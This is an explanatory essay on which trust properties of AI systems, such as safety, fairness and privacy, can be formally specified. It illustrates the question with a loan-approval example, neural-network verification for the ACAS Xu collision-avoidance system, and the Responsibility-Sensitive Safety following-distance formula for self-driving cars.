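# Which trust properties of AI systems can be formally specified: safety, security, reliability, fairness, privacy and explainability

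## What a formal specification is, and which trust properties are said to have one

A formal specification is a requirement on a computer system, written in a mathematical language so that any given system either meets it or does not. Formal verification is a proof that a model of the system meets the specification in every case the model allows. Computer scientists call these and related techniques formal methods. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use them. Validation is the separate task of checking that the specification expresses what people wanted. No proof about the system can do this, because the proof takes the specification as given.

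Public bodies have drawn up lists of the qualities an AI system should have before people rely on it. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) compares guidance from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, the OECD and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and finds that the three converge on accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security and transparency. These terms come from ordinary and legal language, so someone has to turn each one into a formula before anyone can prove that a system has that quality.

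According to one rule of thumb, safety and security are easy to express as formulas, while fairness, privacy, explainability and reliability are hard to express because they depend on ethical judgment or real-world statistics. Judging this rule requires knowing what a proof covers and what kinds of requirement a formula can express.

### What a proof covers and what it assumes

Wing writes the basic task of verification as

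M ⊨ P

which reads "M satisfies P". M is the program, or an abstract model of a larger system, and P is the property. In her example M is a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to take turns, and P is "deadlock free": the parts never reach a state in which each waits for another and nothing moves. A verification tool looks for one of two answers. One is a proof, which covers every input and every behaviour at once, including cases far too numerous to test one by one. The other is a counterexample, a concrete input or run on which the property fails, and engineers can use it to repair the program. (In practice a tool may also run out of time or memory and return neither.)

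Few programs run alone, so the task usually has a further term, a description E of the environment:

E, M ⊨ P

If M is a device driver, E may be a model of the operating system. If M is a self-driving car, E has to cover traffic, roads and pedestrians. The proof holds if the environment behaves as E describes. If pedestrians behave in a way that E rules out, the proof is still mathematically correct, but it no longer applies to the actual driving conditions.

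Programs that learn from examples raise a further difficulty, and for these Wing adds a term D for data:

D, M ⊨ P

D includes the training and test data and also the unseen data that the model will process later. A traditional proof makes a claim about all inputs, but developers expect a learned model to work only on the kinds of data that occur in the real world, so a proof "for all distributions" would prove the wrong thing. Someone therefore has to state which distributions count. Wing gives the example of a recruiting tool that learned from one population of applicants and should be fair on "similar" future populations. The proof needs a formal definition of "similar", which the training data do not supply.

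Wing points out that this can be circular, since the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model. The proof would then rest on what it was supposed to check. She suggests either having statisticians test D with their own methods or starting with a description of the data small enough for a person to inspect, which engineers then refine as verification reveals problems. Both approaches still leave an assumption, but others can at least see it and dispute it.

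### Requirements on one run and requirements on many

Most of the vocabulary for P comes from research on ordinary software. A trace is the sequence of states in one run of a system. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of acceptable traces. A system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property because an inspector can pass or fail each run without looking at the others.

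Trace properties come in two basic forms. A safety property states that some "bad thing" never happens. More exactly, every run that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) explains that one can point to the place where a violation occurred. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for instance that every request receives an answer. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definition: every finite beginning of a run can still continue in a way that satisfies the property, so no finite observation can refute it. The paper also proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

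These technical terms differ from their everyday meanings. A "bad thing" only has to happen at an identifiable moment and need not hurt anyone. Alpern and Schneider, for example, list first-come-first-served among their safety properties. Lamport's "fairness" most commonly concerns whether every process in a computer gets its turn to run, and is unrelated to discrimination. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definition of liveness or safety was correct, because "'good things' and 'bad things' are not well-defined concepts". They instead defended the definitions with examples and the simplicity of the resulting mathematics.

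Some requirements cannot be judged one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider call these hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of the permitted sets. Their examples include noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with secret clearance have no effect on what other users observe, and a limit on the mean response time over all runs. Removing some of a system's possible behaviours can never break a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so that its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Revising the system to always output the secret bit only removes possible behaviours, but it makes the output reveal the secret.

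Finally, a quantitative property puts a requirement on a probability, an average or a distance. Wing cites differential privacy, a definition of privacy that uses a small number to limit how much probabilities can differ. Once a threshold is set, such as a mean response time of at most one second, a quantitative requirement also has a yes-or-no answer for a given system.

### A lending program with four requirements

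The table below shows how these kinds of requirement differ for a learned program that a bank uses to decide loan applications. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) uses a loan-approval network as one of its standard cases. In the table, x is an application and f(x) is the program's decision on it.

| Requirement | As a formula | What a checker must examine | Counterexample |
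|---|---|---|---|
| The program never lends above a limit L | for every x, amount(x) ≤ L | one run | one loan above L |
| Changing the applicant's recorded sex never changes the result | for every x and x′ that differ only in recorded sex, f(x) = f(x′) | two runs, side by side | a pair of applications |
| Approval rates of two groups differ by at most five points | −0.05 ≤ rate(A) − rate(B) ≤ 0.05 | a population of applicants | a population with a wider gap |
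| Every refusal is justified | for every refused x, justified(x) | an agreed meaning of "justified" | none until someone defines the word |

The lending limit is a safety property. A verifier that covers all possible applications needs no information about who will actually apply. But a useless program that never lends anything also satisfies the formula. A bank would therefore add a liveness property, for instance that every application eventually gets a decision, and probably some measure of how good the decisions are.

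Checking the requirement about recorded sex takes two runs of the program, because a single refusal looks the same whether or not sex played a part in it. Seshia and colleagues discuss the related property of monotonicity: if one applicant earns more than another and all else is equal, the first should not be refused a loan that the second would get. They class such pairwise requirements as "two-safety" properties, which in theory are not much harder to verify than ordinary safety properties. But a program can satisfy the requirement about recorded sex by ignoring that field and still treat women and men differently through occupation or working hours. One answer is counterfactual fairness, which compares the actual decision with the decision that would have been made if the protected attribute had a different value. That comparison relies on a causal model, which someone has to supply and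 defend, to determine such things as whether the applicant would have had the same job and income.

The five-point rule is a looser form of demographic parity, under which the probability of approval does not depend on the sensitive attribute at all. The rule is both a quantitative property and a hyperproperty, and whether it holds depends on D. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the program approves 600 of the men and 560 of the women. The gap is four points, so the program passes. The next year, layoffs in an industry that employs mostly women reduce incomes among female applicants, and the same program approves 600 men and 500 women. The gap is now ten points, so the program fails. A proof from the first year would have been sound, but it would have assumed a D that has since changed.

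The second and third requirements are both plausible readings of "the program treats men and women fairly", but with these numbers they conflict. A program that ignores recorded sex satisfies the second requirement in both years but fails the third in the second year. The bank could close the gap by accepting a lower income from women than from men, but then two applications that differ only in recorded sex would get different results, violating the second requirement.

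The requirement that every refusal be justified runs into trouble earlier, because it can mean at least three things. A bank might mean that each refusal carries a reason from an approved list, which an inspector can check on one run of the program. It might mean that the stated reason made the difference, so that changing this item alone would have turned the refusal into an approval, which takes two runs to check. Or it might mean that the people it refused would have defaulted at more than some stated rate. This last reading concerns a population and is hard to check, because the bank does not see whether the people it refused would have repaid. All three readings are precise, but a program that attaches "insufficient income" to every refusal satisfies the first and may well fail the others.

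### The list of trust properties, and where the line might run

Wing takes six properties from two decades of research on trustworthy computing: reliability (does the system do the right thing?), safety (does it do no harm?), security (how vulnerable is it to attack?), privacy (does it protect a person's identity and data?), availability, and usability. For AI systems she adds accuracy on new data, robustness to changes in the input, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability or explainability, and an "ethical" heading that covers how people collected the data and how they will use the results. She notes that the properties overlap and that the list is incomplete.

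Wing writes that some of the desired properties "have yet to be formalized or may not be formalizable", so verification can cover only those that have been formalised. Her examples are transparency and ethics. A few lines earlier, she lists fairness and privacy as properties for which researchers already have formulas. The later version of *Trustworthy AI*, in *Communications of the ACM*, also names two working tools. FairSquare verifies fairness properties of learned models, and LightDP automates checks of differential privacy. The paper adds that legal, policy and social rules could provide a context in which people can ask a formalisable question about the remaining properties. Wing's doubt therefore gives the rule of thumb some support for explainability, which is close to transparency, but none for fairness or privacy.

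Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, comes closer to a two-way division but draws the line elsewhere. His behavioural properties depend only on what a system does. They include safety, security and usefulness, which includes whether the agent does what it is supposed to do. His cognitive properties depend on how the agent decides, that is, on what it knows and which norms it applies. An agent that asserts the earth is flat may be lying or may be ignorant, and one cannot tell which from its output alone. Sifakis treats a privacy breach as a security failure, which moves privacy to the behavioural side, and his usefulness group includes much of what Wing calls reliability. He does call fairness "contested".

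Some narrow properties of particular neural networks can be proved. The published *Trustworthy AI* describes tools, including ReluVal and Neurify, that analyse whole ranges of inputs to a network and give strong guarantees about its robustness. Sifakis's further claim that nobody can prove behavioural properties of neural networks, only test for their failure, is therefore too general.

The first reason for the rule of thumb is that a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of an object, yields a proof or a counterexample, and people can act on either. Fairness can have this advantage too, since the five-point rule is a predicate once somebody has fixed the population. Clarkson and Schneider similarly observe that no single run satisfies or violates a ceiling on mean response time, but the system as a whole does one or the other. A counterexample is less useful for fairness, though.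 An engineer can tell which decision was wrong from a loan above the limit, but not from a ten-point gap in approval rates. Wing lists what counts as a counterexample for a learned model among the open problems.

The second reason is that an ethically loaded word has several defensible formulas. This is true of fairness, but also of robustness, which few people would call an ethical word. Seshia and colleagues describe versions of robustness for one fixed input, for all inputs, and for the average loss over a distribution. A network that meets the all-inputs version also meets the fixed-input version, so an engineer choosing between those two is deciding how strict the requirement should be. Choosing one definition of fairness may mean giving up another, since several common definitions of group fairness provably cannot hold together, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025)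 notes. The second reason therefore has some force, though more because the formulas conflict than because there are many of them. The ethical label does not by itself prevent formal treatment. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) groups causality, fairness and privacy under "Ethical Properties" and sets out to define all three formally.

A finer classification avoids some of these difficulties. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, sorts properties along four dimensions:

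- **System or component.** A requirement may concern a whole vehicle or only the network inside it. Seshia's example for an automatic braking system is that the distance to any object always stays above a minimum, a formula that does not mention the network's inputs or outputs. A formula for the network alone would need a definition of "a car", which nobody knows how to write.
- **Trace property or hyperproperty.** The lending limit is of the first kind and the rule about recorded sex is of the second.
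- **Boolean or quantitative.** Formal methods usually work with true and false, machine learning with costs and rewards. Seshia recommends languages that combine the two.
- **Purpose.** Robustness, safety and fairness belong here.

Words such as "safety" and "fairness" belong only to the purpose dimension and do not determine where a requirement falls on the others. Seshia and colleagues class robustness around one fixed input as a trace property and robustness over all inputs as a hyperproperty. Some security policies are also hyperproperties, as is fairness in a probabilistic form. The braking example also fits the rule of thumb poorly, for a different reason: the part that is hard to formalise is a perceptual task inside a safety system and involves no ethical dispute.

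### Writing, checking and choosing the formula

Much of the disagreement over what can be formalised comes from confusing three questions: whether a property can be written down, whether it can be checked, and whether the formula is the right one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its research plan. It separates specifying precisely which properties a system should have from validating that those properties are desirable, and separates both from designing the system and verifying that it meets the specification.

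The answers can differ for a single requirement. The bank can write a rule that the people it refuses would have defaulted at more than some rate, but it lacks the data to check this. A rule that each refusal carries a reason from an approved list is easy to write and check, but it probably doesn't capture well what applicants mean by a justified decision. For the lending limit, all three answers may be yes, if the bank has chosen L sensibly and the amount in the formula is the amount it pays out.

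Better tools help with the first two questions. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an important action by an AI agent should, where feasible, carry a short certificate that others can check to confirm the action meets a formal rule. The paper says the certificate does not prove that the rule itself reflects safety, legal or ethical requirements, and it leaves that gap to governance and risk management. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on safety, fairness and accountability, there is no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy or on who has the authority to define it.

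*Formal Raising* (2026), which describes a method for training AI systems against explicit ethical properties, also acknowledges that its formulas cannot determine which ethics a society ought to choose or make up for a wrong model of the world, though they can make a chosen ethics testable. In the lending case, the same verifier would work with a permitted gap of two points or ten, so someone at the bank or its regulator has to choose the five-point limit.

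## Safety: a neural network that keeps aircraft apart

Large commercial aircraft carry a system that warns the pilots when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, is a newer design for the same job, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu gives horizontal advice only. It can advise a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn to either side (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary. The advice depends on seven inputs:

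| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the other aircraft, the "intruder", in feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading, in radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians |
| v_own, v_int | speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second |
| τ | seconds until the two aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | the previous advisory |

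Engineers originally computed the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware with little memory. A research group therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units, and produces a score for each advisory. The system then chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

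Earlier versions of the system were tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points, because a network accepts a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds.

### One of the ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten requirements on the networks as formulas. Two of the five authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on compressing the table. The third requirement, φ₃, concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. The network must not answer "clear of conflict", so it has to advise a turn. As a formula:

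for every input with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the four turn scores

In φ₃, "directly ahead" means within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of the nose, and "approaching" means a relative heading ψ of at least 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) is exactly opposite. The angles run from −π to π, so an intruder at ψ = −3.12 is also almost head-on, but the formula does not cover it. Katz and colleagues applied φ₃ to 42 of the 45 networks. They left out the three for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds of vertical separation, presumably because no turn is needed there.

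A checker can judge φ₃ on a single call of a network, and a counterexample is a single set of five numbers.

### How a solver decides the formula

Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The unit outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which case applied to each unit, the network would reduce to linear equations, and standard methods could quickly determine whether they have a solution. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, roughly a 1 followed by 90 zeros.

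A toy network with one input x and two units shows how a solver avoids most of them. Let h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. The solver must prove that y ≤ 1 for every x between 0 and 2.

1. The solver looks for a violation, an x between 0 and 2 with y > 1.
2. Since x is never negative in this range, h₁ = x. This unit needs no split.
3. The value x − 1 can be negative or positive, so the solver splits h₂ into two cases.
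4. If x ≤ 1, then h₂ = 0 and y = x. A violation would need x > 1, which contradicts the case.
5. If x ≥ 1, then h₂ = x − 1 and y = 2 − x. A violation would need x < 1, which is again a contradiction.

Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds for all infinitely many inputs. If the property were y ≤ 0.9, the case x ≤ 1 would contain a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule and repairs the violations as it searches. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. After each split, it recalculates the range of values that other units can take, which often settles their cases as well. If the ranges contradict each other, Reluplex discards the case and may undo several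 earlier splits at once. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 per cent of the units often settled all the others. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Reluplex proved φ₃ for all 42 networks in just under eight hours of total computing time, with 52,080 splits. It took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks that "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and slow, and it timed out on the remaining four. Proving that a single network answers "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away took 50 hours. Reluplex reached no answer on φ₇, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large, across the full range of distances, angles and speeds.

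The solver also found violations of two properties. Property φ₂ requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even for a distant intruder. They do not say who made that judgement. Property φ₈ requires a network that has just advised a weak left turn to either repeat that advisory or answer "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large. The counterexample revealed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the plan was to retrain the network.

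The solver returned the same kind of answer for φ₂ and φ₈, but people excused the behaviour in one case and changed the network in the other. Choosing between these responses is part of validation. The check for φ₈ used the lookup table as its standard of correctness, so it could not reveal a mistake in the table.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning they concern a network's output for a given input and do not cover what the aircraft does next. Keeping aircraft apart is a closed-loop task, because each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next input, until the aircraft have passed each other.

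The numbers in φ₃ illustrate the gap. Two aircraft flying head-on at 980 and 960 feet per second approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If both are at the same altitude, they will pass well within 500 feet of each other even though the network has correctly advised a turn. To prevent this, the system has to act much earlier, in situations that φ₃ does not describe.

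Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed-loop requirement for the same 45 networks. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and τ is zero. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, just outside the range in which the networks operate. The requirement, which is a safety property in the technical sense, is that no encounter starting this way reaches an unsafe state.

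The proof also needs a description of the environment, and Bak and Tran chose a favourable one:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The aircraft itself also keeps a constant speed, and it follows every advisory immediately and at exactly the stated turn rate.
- The sensors make no errors.

Real intruders manoeuvre, pilots react late and sensors are noisy. Bak and Tran reasoned that the system should at least be safe without these difficulties. A bad sensor or a slow pilot also cannot explain a collision under such ideal conditions.

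Their method first rounds the state of the two aircraft to a grid before it reaches a network. Every network then behaves like a finite table, and one can find out what it does in a grid cell by running it once. The search starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all unsafe states into small sets, according to position, speeds, heading and previous advisory.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if they were following that advisory.
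3. Run the networks on the grid cells that cover those earlier positions, and keep only the cells in which a network would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining cells. If none remain, no encounter leads to this set. If a cell lies more than 60,760 feet out, the search has found a complete path to a near collision.

Starting from the danger zone saves work because most possible encounters never come near it. Cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 sets to check.

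The proof attempt failed within a minute. Bak and Tran used the original networks, without rounding, to replay the paths they had found, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet. In one encounter, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. A longer operating range might fix this. In a more worrying encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back, causing a near collision that would not otherwise have happened.

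In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the near collision, the advice switched from weak left to strong right, just as the direction of the intruder passed from −π to π. These angles represent the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of the scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

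They then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. The answer depended heavily on the speeds they allowed:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | near collisions with the original networks |
| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | a near collision with the original networks, at an own speed of 964 |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | proof of safety for the system with rounding |
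| 200 | 185 | proof of safety for the system with rounding |

The proof for fast aircraft took about 32 minutes, but it has two gaps. First, it covers only the system with rounding, and Bak and Tran warn that the original networks may still be unsafe. Second, the analysis checks the distance between aircraft only once a second, so two aircraft approaching at more than 1,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

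### Why the proofs about single calls were not enough

The two sets of results are consistent. The networks can satisfy φ₃ and still steer an aircraft into a near collision, because φ₃ covers only a small region of inputs and contains no equation for how an aircraft moves. Proving more properties of this kind would help only if someone also showed that, together with the laws of motion, they imply that the aircraft stay apart. Advisories are also hard to judge in isolation. In the near collision where the advice switched suddenly from left to right, the weak left turn and the strong right turn may each be defensible, but switching from one to the other left the aircraft in the intruder's path.

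The closed-loop requirement is also hard to choose. No avoidance system can guarantee that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other if a faster intruder is trying to collide, so the requirement has to include limits on how the intruder may behave. The original evaluation of the system avoided this by measuring risk, comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system in encounters simulated from statistical models of air traffic. A system that prevents many collisions and causes a few is an improvement by this measure, even though it fails the stricter requirement.

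Bak and Tran also simulated encounters from random starting conditions, under their own ideal assumptions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced 17 near collisions on average, or about one in 88,000. When vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million. These are not accident rates, since real traffic is not spread evenly over all speeds and angles. Most of the same-altitude failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no near collision had an own speed above 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. Engineers relying on random testing alone would probably have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk.

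### What the tools can verify now

Researchers compare verification tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

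The benchmarks still include the ten properties from 2017, split into 186 tasks with a time limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It calculates bounds layer by layer on a graphics processor and splits cases where the bounds are too loose.

The largest parameter counts overstate what these tools can do. The network with 138 million parameters classifies images, and some of its 18 tasks let only a single pixel vary. Another benchmark uses two small image classifiers that are transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. They have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly. In a benchmark on chatbots that should disclose that they are not human, a separate language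 model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and the verifier examines only a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that receives them. Many of the image tasks concern local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged.

A benchmark called cersyve tests closed-loop requirements on a small scale, with tasks that have between two and six state variables. The network under test includes both the controller and the equations of motion. The tool has to show that every state a safety certificate marks as safe respects the constraints and leads to another state marked as safe. If so, a system that starts in one of these states stays safe for as long as it runs.

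The tools also make mistakes. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one. In the 2026 main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for fourth-placed NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one for the winner. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Two researchers, one of them Bak, built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

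These counts may miss some false proofs, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance and discover a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore include tasks with known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers plan to explore using known answers in the scoring.

### Proofs over real numbers and programs that round

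A formula such as φ₃ treats distances, weights and scores as real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. If a network contained this sum, a proof that the result is always 1 would be correct for real numbers but could be wrong for the program. Trained networks rarely contain such extreme values, but smaller rounding errors can accumulate over the layers and decide the outcome when two advisories have almost the same score.

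Rounding inside the solver creates a separate risk, because it could lead the solver to discard a case that contains a violation. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of the simplex method and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee correct answers. The 2017 results are therefore strong evidence about the networks, but not strict proofs.

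Counterexamples are easier to trust because anyone can run the network on the reported input, as Bak and Tran did when they replayed their near collisions. But rounding can still matter. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted range, and the rules could accept both answers. Since 2026, inputs must satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample no longer counts against tools that reported a proof. The organisers also specified which software version runs the network, since a borderline counterexample may be valid on one version and invalid on another.

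Some tools take rounding into account. PyRAT's developers claim that the tool, which came third in 2026, computes bounds that remain correct under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would expose errors in the solver, including those due to rounding. To cover the network on board an aircraft as well, the formula would have to describe the floating-point operations that the aircraft's hardware performs and their order.

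## Safety on the road: a formula for following distance

Bak and Tran had to assume that the intruder flies straight, because no system can guarantee separation from a pilot who might do anything. Road traffic raises the same problem at much closer range, since a car in the middle lane of a full motorway cannot escape if the drivers on both sides swerve into it. The only sure way to avoid such situations is not to drive. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore proposed a weaker requirement. A self-driving car should never cause a collision, and it should be careful enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. All three worked at Mobileye, an Intel company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

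Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a model that writes as formulas one reading of the duty of care, the rule in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The model has to match how people understand that duty and be simple enough for engineers to prove that a car complies. It also has to let the car drive briskly enough not to block traffic, a requirement that isn't about safety. The distance a car keeps from the car ahead is the simplest part of the model, so it is where safety would most likely be free of ethical judgment.

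### Deriving the distance

Suppose the leading car brakes hard without warning. In the worst case, the following car is accelerating at that moment, takes some time to react and then brakes only gently. The derivation uses the two speeds, v_follow and v_lead, and four assumed values: the response time ρ, the follower's highest acceleration a, the follower's gentlest braking b_follow and the leader's hardest braking b_lead.

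1. During the response time, the follower travels v_follow·ρ + ½·a·ρ², and its speed rises to v_follow + a·ρ.
2. It then brakes to a stop over a further (v_follow + a·ρ)² / (2·b_follow).
3. The leader stops after v_lead² / (2·b_lead).
4. The gap must be at least the difference between the two stopping distances:

d_min = v_follow·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_follow + a·ρ)² / (2·b_follow) − v_lead² / (2·b_lead)

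A negative result counts as zero. For example, two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower takes one second to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time. It covers 31.5 metres before it brakes and is then moving at 33 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 136 metres to stop. The leader stops in 56 metres, so the safe distance is about 111 metres. If the follower brakes at 6 m/s², the safe distance is 66 metres.

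A proof by induction extends this from one emergency to a whole drive. The situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below d_min. The follower may then accelerate by at most a during the response time, after which it must brake at b_follow or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. No collision can happen before the situation becomes dangerous, and at that moment the gap is still just large enough for this response to work. Once the danger has passed, the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation. The car only has to compare its current gap with d_min. With several cars nearby, it does this for each of them and obeys the strictest limit.

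This requirement includes the equations of motion, unlike the property φ₃ for the aircraft networks. It is also a safety property in the technical sense. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a KeYmaera X proof of the rule for driving in one lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete control decisions.

The original proof relies on the follower's assumed braking being weaker than the leader's, a condition that the statement of the result leaves out. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that without this condition the formula can give a distance that is too short to prevent a crash. If the leader brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and the follower at 8, with the other values as before, the formula gives a safe distance of zero because the follower needs less road to stop. But the follower gains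 9.6 metres on the leader before their speeds match, so a car starting 5 metres behind would hit the leader, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded, added a second formula for such cases.

### Choosing the braking values

The proof holds for both 4 and 6 m/s². The table shows how the choice affects traffic when all cars are five metres long, drive at 30 m/s and keep exactly the minimum distance.

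| Follower brakes at least at | Leader brakes at most at | Safe distance | Gap in time | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 111 m | 3.7 s | 930 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 66 m | 2.2 s | 1,520 |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 77 m | 2.6 s | 1,310 |
| 6 m/s² | no limit | 122 m | 4.1 s | 850 |

Suppose the designers assume the car can brake at 6 m/s², but it manages only 4 on a wet road. If the leader brakes as hard as it can, the car hits it at about 19 m/s, or 69 km/h. The crash doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the car can brake at the chosen rate. Had the designers chosen 4, the car would have stopped in time, but a lane full of such cars would carry about 40 per cent less traffic, even on dry days. Even 66 metres is a long gap by ordinary standards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that motorway drivers often keep much less than 45 metres at this speed.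 A computer can partly make up the difference by reacting faster. A response time of 0.2 seconds would reduce the 66 metres to 28.

Measuring braking power and always using the worst value doesn't work well, because cars would then keep impractically long distances in good conditions. Koopman and colleagues show how widely the required distance varies. Braking depends on tyres, worn or overheated brakes, slope, curves and ice, and a leader with better tyres may stop faster than anyone assumed. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculated distances from 1.4 metres, for a follower with excellent brakes behind a leader with poor ones, to 727 metres, for a follower on ice behind a leader with excellent grip.

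They propose dividing driving conditions into narrow ranges, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving safety separately for each. This recovers a good deal of lost road space, but the car has to estimate which range it is in, and it can be wrong. Someone still has to decide how likely ice must be before the car switches to the cautious range.

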